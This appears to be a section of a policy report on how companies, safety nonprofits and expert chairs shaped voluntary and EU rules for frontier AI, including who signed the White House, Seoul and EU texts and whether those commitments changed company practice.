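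Proving industry influence would require knowing the chairs' reasons for each change, which they gave publicly for the second draft's rules on external assessment. The companies probably had some influence on the decision on discrimination, given the identical requests, the timing and the companies' leverage. But the legal argument was strong enough that the chairs might have made the same decision without the companies' influence, and the chairs' confidentiality declarations keep them from settling the question.

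### The energy exemption

The clearest possible departure from the Act concerns energy. The Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they do not know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. The second draft repeated this and added items including the location and owner of the hardware, the mix of energy sources and the emissions from training. The final form covers the energy used in training and the method of estimating it. Omitting the extra items is easy to defend, since the Act does not require them.

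But the form also excuses a provider that cannot make an estimate because a supplier of computing power or hardware has not given it critical information. The Act contains no such exception. Microsoft does not ask for one or mention energy in its two papers, although in both it objects to recording the computing power used to run a model. It is not known who proposed the exception.

A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The member then complained to the European Ombudswoman, who opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026).

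If the Commission's position is correct, a clause on any subject, not only energy, can require less than the law does as long as the rest of the code is good enough. A signatory could then complete the form correctly and still fall short of the Act, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Carpenter's proposal to measure capture against the statute fits this case unusually well, but it also requires that the industry wanted the departure from the statute, and there is no public evidence of that.

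The Ombudswoman asked the Commission to address the energy requirements and explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the code general validity across the EU, as the complainant had suggested, and requested a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

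## Safety nonprofits and outside experts as co-authors

A few research nonprofits and academics also shaped these texts. They proposed ideas that governments later used, advised companies on their safety frameworks and drafted the EU code. Some had worked for the developers, and others joined them later.

### A white paper by company staff and academics

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, was published in July 2023, the same month as the White House pledges. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with a developer or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one each with Microsoft and Cohere. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Four belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, and the rest came mainly from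 universities, think tanks and a law firm. Three of the six lead authors were company staff. But a listed author might only have given detailed feedback or attended a workshop, and did not necessarily endorse every claim.

The group argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread quickly through copying, theft or open release. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, collect information from developers and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. They thought self-regulation was an important first step but "unlikely to provide sufficient protection". The company employees in the group therefore co-authored a document that went well beyond what their employers promised the White House that month.

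| Proposal in July 2023 | What later official texts did with it |
|---|---|
| Assess risks by testing for dangerous abilities | Seoul commitment I; compulsory in the EU code |
| Have outside experts examine models | Recommended in the Hiroshima Code; Seoul signatories only explain "how, if at all" they do it; compulsory in the EU code, with exceptions |
| Let the assessed risk decide whether and how to release a model | Seoul commitments II to IV, with each company setting its own rules; also in the EU code |
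| Keep monitoring models after release | Hiroshima action 2; also in the EU code |
| Give regulators information about development | The EU's AI Act and code |
| Protect whistleblowers | A separate commitment in drafts of the EU code, which the chairs dropped |
| License release, and possibly development | In none of the four texts |

The voluntary texts mostly include the proposals that a company could carry out itself. Proposals that needed a regulator appear only in the EU, if at all.

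The overlap does not prove that officials took these ideas from the paper, since Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that versions of their standards were already "being considered in various forms in existing regulatory proposals". They anticipated the process better, suggesting that developers work with academics and civil society to pilot safety practices that could become national and then international standards. Two months later, Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy with advice from ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR.

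Several contributors to the paper later helped produce the official texts. Jade Leung, a lead author who was then at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute and co-wrote its account of how Britain secured the Seoul commitments. Markus Anderljung of GovAI became a vice-chair for the EU code, as did Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who had given feedback on the paper. Their later roles make it plausible that the paper directly influenced the official texts, though they could also have learned from the official discussions.

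### METR

METR contributed the basic design of the responsible scaling policy, and after Seoul it helped other companies see what such a policy might contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and used excerpts from them to expand on the Seoul commitments. This gave the 13 other original signatories practical help, but it also made the three companies' choices the obvious model for everyone else. METR has since kept a public list of frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with a note that inclusion does not mean endorsement.

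METR also works for governments. It has a paid contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of a model, and the UK institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) helps fund it. Most of its money comes from foundations and individual donors. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers.

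METR accepts free use of AI companies' models for evaluations, research and engineering, and calls this access "significant". It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is more independent than an auditor paid by its client, but it still depends on companies for access to unreleased models. A developer that disliked its findings could presumably decline to work with it again.

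Safety nonprofits hire from a small pool of people. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, according to the donation platform Giving What We Can. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the technique leading developers use to train models on human feedback. Barnes has written that METR must hire people who might otherwise work for frontier developers, because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR needs much the same expertise as the companies to judge those arguments.

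### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI contributed mainly to the EU code, which Anderljung helped write. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), other staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the AI Act through the Commission's research centre. GovAI also seconded people to the British technology department and to the OECD, which runs the reporting scheme for the Hiroshima Code.

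In the same year, GovAI advised frontier companies on designing their safety frameworks and gave them feedback on drafts, and one of its researchers helped write the EU's rules for these frameworks. The advisory work gave GovAI a good view of what companies could realistically do. It also gave companies a sympathetic adviser with a colleague among the drafters, although there is no evidence that anyone misused the connection.

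GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. Its main funders were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. METR also receives money through the last two. Before it became an independent charity, GovAI said in an undated conflict-of-interest policy that it did not accept donations from for-profit organisations and that most of its funding until then had come from Open Philanthropy.

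The same policy disclosed that Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, chaired its advisory board while leading work on long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI asked people with moderate or strong conflicts of interest to withdraw from the affected decisions, and asked those with strong conflicts not to give an opinion on them either. Dafoe later co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement of its Frontier Safety Framework.

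People have also moved in the other direction. GovAI's 2025 graduates went to the UK institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body for safety standards, and at least one of its visiting scholars went to Microsoft. GovAI's listed affiliates include people at SaferAI, the think tank RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as well as the lead writer of an edition of the International AI Safety Report. A government seeking several independent opinions on frontier AI could easily end up consulting people who had worked together.

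### SaferAI and other contributors

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, has perhaps the most awkward combination of roles. It rates companies' safety frameworks, advises governments and co-wrote the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Siméon Campos, described these roles openly in a talk, but when introducing the organisation he did not say who funds it or whether G42 paid for the work. Campos also worked on *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with companies' published documents and was meant to inform talks between regulators and providers.

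The EU code had models besides company frameworks. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Campos traced the structure of the safety chapter to risk management in older industries such as aviation, chemicals and nuclear power. Under this approach, a company identifies the ways its product could cause harm, analyses each one, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. SaferAI had published its own attempt to combine this approach with AI companies' practices, and Campos said the code had "largely improved upon" it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report on how companies should divide responsibility for risk internally, similarly explains the code's requirements partly through best practice in other safety-critical industries.

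Groups outside this circle also contributed. Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI presented its views to the working groups several times, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Some civil society experts could therefore do more than vote on questions in the plenaries. The Open Data Institute (ODI) gave three rounds of feedback on the transparency chapter. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, also took part.

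The Future of Life Institute has a much smaller documented role. The institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, runs a website, *AI Act Documents*, that publishes the EU code with machine translations. The site has made the code easier to read, but publishing the code does not make the institute a co-author.

### The chairs of the safety and security chapter

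Nine of the EU code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs led the three working groups that produced the safety and security chapter. *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, gives their backgrounds as of September 2024.

| Working group | Name and role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna |
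| Risk assessment | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Researcher on AI standards at Oxford; earlier work on algorithmic bias |
| Risk assessment | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent designer; helped to build the UK AI Safety Institute's research team; formerly at DeepMind |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Professor at the University of Montreal; scientific director of the research institute Mila |
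| Technical safeguards | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Head of the KIRA Center, a Berlin nonprofit; lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety |
| Technical safeguards | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Doctoral student at Cambridge; former British government adviser who co-founded the AI Safety Institute |
| Internal governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Fellow at Stanford; member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 |
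| Internal governance | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Researcher at GovAI; formerly on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office |
| Internal governance | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Doctoral student in computer science at Stanford |

The announcement did not include declarations of interest by the chairs. Their biographies show few links to companies. Zacherl was the only one of the nine who had worked for a frontier developer, and none worked for one at the time.

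Links among the chairs were more common. Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, Bengio chaired Privitera's scientific report, and both Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up the British institute. Rajkumar and Anderljung also co-wrote a paper on AI agents that appeared in January 2025, halfway through the drafting. Before the announcement, three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

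One vice-chair, Rajkumar, soon moved to a company that the code covers. When he spoke at a GovAI event on 10 November 2025, four months after the code was published, he was working on international policy at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his drafting. However, Anderljung and colleagues had listed mandatory "cooling off" periods for regulators who join companies they oversaw as one possible protection against capture. The chairs were unpaid experts, not regulators, but the reasoning seems to apply about equally well to people who write the rules.

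### The case that experts narrowed the agenda

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how safety research could help companies avoid regulation even if the research is good. Yew and Judge start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help companies avoid existing law and methods that help them change future law, and they put AI evaluations in the second category. Companies promise certain safeguards if a test finds a dangerous ability, and they make the promise credible by describing the tests as scientific. They also describe the science as immature, which gives them a reason to oppose detailed legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2024 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary system look more rigorous, and the cycle repeats.

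Yew and Judge think outside researchers help sustain this cycle. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to a fund that gives grants to independent safety researchers, and Meta has paid university staff to develop tests. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which earned their income from the banks whose bonds they rated. They do not argue that the tests are useless or make any claim about researchers' motives. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which does AI safety research, so this criticism comes partly from inside the field.

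Other critics object to the focus on safety. Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety* that governments and corporations dominate the discussion of safety, and that this discussion can give exploitative AI "a veneer of safety". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees the American safety institute's agreements with developers as a sign that companies persuaded the government to rely on "industry-centered expertise".

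The rating-agency comparison does not fit METR or GovAI well, because neither depends on developers' fees. The argument about immature science fits better. Anderljung and colleagues also called the relevant standards "nascent" and warned that premature government action "could risk ossification". But they did not treat immature science as a reason to wait, and thought governments could immediately start supporting standards and consider collecting more information from developers.

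The list of risks is the best evidence for a shared agenda. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks and evading human control. OpenAI's December 2023 framework had four very similar categories. The four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter of the final EU code must assess are also almost the same. A network that included company staff had settled on this list two years before the code appeared, and one of the network's members was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code.

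This continuity does not explain why discrimination was dropped from the list, since the same chairs had included it in their first two drafts and Ziosi had studied algorithmic bias. Company preferences do not fully explain the final list either, because the chairs kept harmful manipulation on it over Microsoft's objection.

### When companies objected

Defenders of the experts reply that hardly anyone else could have done the job. Campos called the drafting of the EU code "a highly expert-driven process" and considered this essential to its success, because few people understand frontier AI and even fewer understand how to manage its risks. This is true of questions such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, but the argument is weaker when deciding which harms matter, since experts on discrimination, labour or copyright know things that AI safety researchers often don't.

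The defenders' other claim, that these groups often asked for more than companies wanted, is fairly well supported. On 4 July 2025, after a Commission presentation implied that the final code would drop its provisions on public transparency, SaferAI and three other AI policy or safety groups (CeSIA, Pour Demain and The Future Society) signed a protest letter. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists them as signatories alongside the Council. At least some safety groups were therefore willing to side with writers on an issue that had little to do with catastrophe. The letter seems to have had limited success, since the lawmakers later complained about last-minute cuts.

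GovAI and the companies also wanted different things on external evaluation. GovAI's researchers worked out how third parties could check whether a company was following its own safety framework, and GovAI held a meeting in Paris in February 2025 on what outsiders should do. The EU chairs, including GovAI's Anderljung, later refused Microsoft's request to make external assessment optional, although they granted some of its other requests. People outside the process cannot tell which chairs resisted which requests.

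The groups have also criticised particular companies. Shortly before releasing a new model, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against insider threats at one of its security levels, and Campos publicly doubted its explanation. GovAI's researchers raised concerns about clauses that let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model. ARC Evals had suggested a version of this clause in 2023, with strict conditions, so companies could cite one safety nonprofit to support a practice that another criticised.

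Some of the researchers also doubted the voluntary approach itself. In their 2023 article for GovAI, Ee and O'Brien wrote that the White House pledges might be either "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, but experts surveyed by GovAI in collaboration with the OECD generally agreed that several stakeholders should set them.

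## Which companies took part and which had to follow

Unlike the outside experts who helped to shape the texts, the companies had duties under them. A company could help write a text, sign it once it was finished, or have to comply without doing either. Anthropic helped write the Seoul commitments, at least indirectly, because its responsible scaling policy supplied much of their structure. The Chinese developer 01.AI signed them in February 2025, almost nine months after the two governments had published them. By then it could only accept or decline them. DeepSeek has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code. It must still obey the AI Act for any model it puts on the EU market, and the code is the most detailed official account of how to comply.

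### Who signed what

The same company often took different positions on different texts. In the table, the White House and Seoul columns show when each company joined. The workshop column is incomplete because Corporate Europe Observatory named only 11 of the invited organisations, which probably numbered a little over 30. The AI Office may or may not have invited the companies marked "Not named". The last column follows the European Commission's September 2026 list.

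| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | EU provider workshops | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Invited | Signed |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | Invited | Refused |
| Inflection | July 2023 | May 2024 | Not named | Not signed |
| Cohere, IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 | Not named | Signed |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | Not named | Not signed |
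| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | Not named | Not signed |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | Invited | Not signed |
| Mistral | No | May 2024 | Invited | Signed |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | Not named | Safety and security chapter only |
| G42, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | May 2024 | Not named | Not signed |
| Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI | No | February 2025 | Not named | Not signed |
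| Hugging Face, Silo AI, SoftBank | No | No | Invited | Not signed |
| Aleph Alpha and 12 others | No | No | Not named | Signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | No | No | Not named | Not signed |

Seven companies have signed all three texts in full, and five of them belonged to the first White House group. The other two members of that group, Meta and Inflection, have not signed the EU code. When the G7 code came out, Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* supported all eleven actions and praised the code for extending the White House commitments beyond the US. Inflection probably still supported such codes but was no longer a frontier developer, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

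The eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 accepted a slightly different text. In July, the promises about particular models had covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier, including GPT-4. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This mattered considerably for a company such as Salesforce, which was unlikely to overtake GPT-4 and would have had very few obligations under the July wording. It is not publicly known who asked for the change.

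Other parts of the text were still a poor fit for the newcomers. Wang and colleagues note that promising stronger security for model weights seems inappropriate for companies that largely do not develop models. Apple was the last to join, in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. Earlier signatories tended to score higher when Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had kept their promises. That could mean the text fitted the first signatories best, but those companies also included most of the leading model developers.

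The EU list has changed more than the others. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, at the start of August 2025. The European Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026 and 21 in September, with no explanation for the change on the September page. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the list throughout. Many of the others are much smaller firms, such as the French developers Pleias and Linagora. These firms are unlikely to fall under the safety and security chapter, which contains the code's most demanding duties, so fewer companies have taken on those duties than have signed the code.

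Google said it signed in the hope that the code, "as applied", would help Europeans get good AI tools quickly. It estimated that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034. Google presented its signature as the start of further lobbying, promising to be "an active voice" for a pro-innovation approach.

### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Meta had about as much access to the drafters as any company. MLex's *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* listed Meta, OpenAI and Google among those invited to the first provider workshop, on 23 October 2024. In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. Its top lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. The chairs then softened several provisions that large companies had attacked, but Meta still refused to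 sign.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, which had come out eight days earlier. According to *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), he said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he did not say which clauses he meant. He also said it would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

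Meta's refusal to sign counts against the idea that the largest companies controlled the text. A less favourable interpretation is that Meta helped weaken the code by threatening not to sign, and then did not sign anyway. Supporting this interpretation would require evidence that the chairs made concessions specifically to win over Meta, and none is public. According to Kroet, Meta can expect more inspections because it stayed outside the code.

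Meta did sign the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026, as did Google, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026). That September, six developers signed an accord with President Trump. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest American companies, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. If the reports are right, the accord is the clearest case so far of a government adopting a text written by a company executive.

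xAI, Elon Musk's company, accepted the EU chapter with the most demanding duties and rejected the two that apply to every provider. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It singled out the copyright provisions as overreach. By the end of 2025, xAI had also published a risk management framework of the kind promised at Seoul, so the safety chapter asked for a familiar type of document. The Seoul text has nothing on copyright.

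Mistral, the main European challenger to the American developers, also had a place in the provider workshops. On 3 July 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the heads of other European companies signed a letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for general-purpose and high-risk AI. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, found his signature hard to understand, because he had said publicly three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. They are not neutral, since Caroli had advised Brando Benifei in the European Parliament and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, took part in the drafting.

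About a week after the letter, Mistral agreed to sign the code. It was the first leading AI company to do so, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which reported OpenAI's decision on 11 July as the second. Mistral does not appear to have explained its reasons publicly. Signing is compatible with the letter, since a company might prefer a delay but, failing that, choose the route to compliance that promises less paperwork.

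Mistral has since made the familiar complaint about capture, that established companies use regulation against their rivals. When calls to slow down and regulate AI multiplied in the US in September 2026, it accused some AI companies of exploiting the moment to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). Two months later, however, Mistral itself joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

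### Chinese developers

Three of the 20 Seoul signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese. The UK government emphasised their participation, announcing that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised not to develop or deploy models with unmanageable risks. However, METR listed no published safety framework from any of the three as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Mistral, Inflection and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute had not published one either.

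No major Chinese developer has signed the EU code. Corporate Europe Observatory named only American and European companies and Japan's SoftBank as workshop invitees, so it is unclear whether Chinese developers declined to take part or never had the chance. Anyone could comment informally on the published drafts, but this was a poor substitute for meeting the chairs.

At home, Chinese developers follow binding rules as well as voluntary ones. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services came into force in August 2023, before the Hiroshima Code. They make companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China responsible for illegal content and for sourcing training data lawfully. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, further rules have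 required companies to label AI-generated content. These rules mostly address content and the control of information, whereas the Seoul commitments address severe risks from a model's abilities.

DeepSeek signed the Chinese domestic commitments of December 2024, which are closer to the Seoul text and contain promises similar to some of those it did not make at Seoul. Practices from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may therefore have reached DeepSeek through a Chinese text, although it had no visible part in the international one. Chinese companies could also have developed some of these practices independently, since testing and securing a model are fairly obvious things to do.

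### Small developers, open weights and downstream firms

Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek have all released the weights of some of their most capable models, but they did not act as a group on the EU code. Mistral signed it, Meta refused and DeepSeek is not among the signatories. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known platform for sharing such models, was on the workshop list, so a company with a strong interest in open release could speak to the chairs.

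The AI Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing some of the documentation required of other providers, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. For the most advanced models, open release makes some safety duties harder to carry out, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or monitor how they use them.

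Small companies complained mostly about timing. On 30 June 2025, 33 European start-up founders and investors warned that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist "in workable form". Caroli and Uuk replied that companies had known the date since at least June 2024 and that only a handful faced the strictest rules. They thought any provider could meet the transparency and copyright duties. The Commission's list of signatories includes small firms, which partly supports this view, although a signature does not show how much compliance will cost.

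Many start-ups build products on someone else's general-purpose model and do not train their own. The EU calls them downstream providers. They could take part in the plenary but not in the provider workshops, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a firm that modifies a model normally becomes a model provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few start-ups would use that much on a frontier model, so most have no duties under the code, but they depend on what it requires of their suppliers.

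Civil society groups protested that the third draft shifted responsibility for assessing some risks solely to these downstream firms. Corporate Europe Observatory called this a long-standing aim of large technology companies. Suppose a small company sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on a large developer's model. The third draft made it optional for the developer to assess the risk of discrimination, whereas the AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and places duties on the company that sells it. The small company would have to look for bias in a model whose training data it had never seen.

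The small company could reasonably do part of this work, because it knows which jobs the software is for and how employers will use the rankings, while the model's developer does not. But testing the finished product may not show whether a bias comes from the model, and only the developer can retrain the model to remove it. The complaint is somewhat overstated, because the third draft still required developers to assess discrimination in some cases, and the final code strengthened that duty. Even so, downstream firms can't count on their supplier having tested for discrimination.

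Kaplan also cited the interests of European companies that build on others' models, but as an argument against the code. Some of these companies probably do want cheaper models with fewer restrictions, and others want more test results from their suppliers. A single seat for "downstream providers" would not have settled this disagreement, but regular workshops would at least have shown the chairs how common each view was.

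### The Hiroshima Friends Group

In May 2024, about six months after the G7 published its code, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the G7's work on advanced AI. It started with 49 countries and regions, including the G7 members. The other members could endorse the code but had no formal part in negotiating it.

Six more countries joined between May and December 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications: Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Vietnam. The group first met face to face on 27 and 28 February 2025, three weeks after the OECD launched the questionnaire for companies. The G7 had therefore finished both the code and the main tool for monitoring it before the wider group met in person. Members may have commented earlier by other means, but the ministry's published timeline lists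 no such consultation. At the February meeting, the group also launched a Partners' Community, a companion body for outside organisations.

Joining required little of these countries, because few of the new members have frontier developers. They could benefit from joining if foreign companies tested their models more carefully. But they had no formal opportunity to ask for tests in their own languages or for research on harms more common in poorer countries. Developers made promises about languages only in the separate New Delhi pledges of 2026.

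## Whether the commitments asked for anything new

Joining the Friends Group required little of countries, and signing may have required little of some companies too. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI when the White House announced its commitments, noted that the companies might already be following most of them. That could be true of OpenAI but not of a smaller signatory such as Cohere, so each company has to be checked separately.

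### How to measure additionality

Measuring additionality means knowing what a company did before signing, what the text required, what the company did afterwards, and what it would have done without the commitment. Old policies show earlier practice, and the texts are public. Later practice is harder to establish because companies keep much of their safety work confidential. What a company would have done otherwise is always a guess, though one can improve it by looking at similar companies that did not sign, whether activity clusters around a deadline, and other possible causes such as a new law.

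OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, five months before it promised at the Seoul summit to have one, so that promise required nothing new. The South Korean company Naver had no framework before the summit and published one afterwards. Signing may have led Naver to write it, or Naver may have been about to write one anyway, in which case signing made little difference.

### The White House scores

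Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

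The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. OpenAI's score breaks down as follows.

| Commitment | Indicators | Met by OpenAI | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 2 | |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 4 | 4 | |
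| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | Helping citizens to understand AI |
| Total | 30 | 25 | |

OpenAI's score of 83.3% is 25 divided by 30. Every indicator has the same weight, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much as rewards for reporting flaws. Weighting the eight commitments equally would raise OpenAI's score only slightly, to 85%.

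Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, whether the average is 17%, as in Wang and colleagues' abstract, or 23%, as in their results. The two figures differ because Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero but credit it with all three indicators in their table. The signatories met 8 of a possible 48 indicators (17%) without Palantir's points and 11 (23%) with them.

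The scores measure only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero on securing its model weights may still have protected them. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company might reasonably keep its security arrangements secret. The scores can also overstate what companies did. Labelling had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images satisfied it automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

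The study also can't show that signing changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. The researchers searched for actions "since the beginning of 2023", so a reward programme opened that spring, before the pledges existed, could earn the same point as one opened in the autumn. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies that want to sell a model have a reason to describe what it can do, whether or not they have made a pledge.

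Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. These agreements were new, since the institute did not exist when the two companies made their pledges, but it is unclear whether the pledges or the institute's creation led to them.

The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the text of the commitments fitted the first group better. The researchers would like future signatories to report publicly within six months on what they have done, partly to show whether any of it is something they would not have done otherwise.

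A year after the commitments were made, MIT Technology Review's Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to a summary in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, the companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy".

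### Counting the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to assess because the main promise had a visible product and a deadline.

| Date | Signatories | With a published safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the Seoul summit, May 2024 | 16 | 3 |
| Just after the deadline, February 2025 | 20 | 12, including a draft by xAI |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12 |

Among the original 16 companies, the number with a framework rose from three to ten. The other two frameworks came from Nvidia and Magic, which joined days before the deadline and had probably drafted theirs before signing. That leaves seven companies whose first framework might have resulted from the promise: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

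Eight signatories missed the deadline, although two of them, IBM and Samsung, partly complied. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six had published nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that two of these six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no public framework in June 2026. It does not cover the other four. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because companies that follow the safety chapter of the EU code submit theirs to the AI Office.

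The increase within nine months is the best evidence that any of the voluntary texts changed what companies did. No law required a framework yet, since the AI Act's duties for providers began in August 2025 and California passed its law on frontier AI that September. But drafts of the EU code already included a requirement for frameworks in late 2024, so a company that expected to sign it had a second reason to write one. This could explain why Microsoft and Amazon wrote frameworks, but it is a weaker explanation for G42 and Naver, which have not signed the code.

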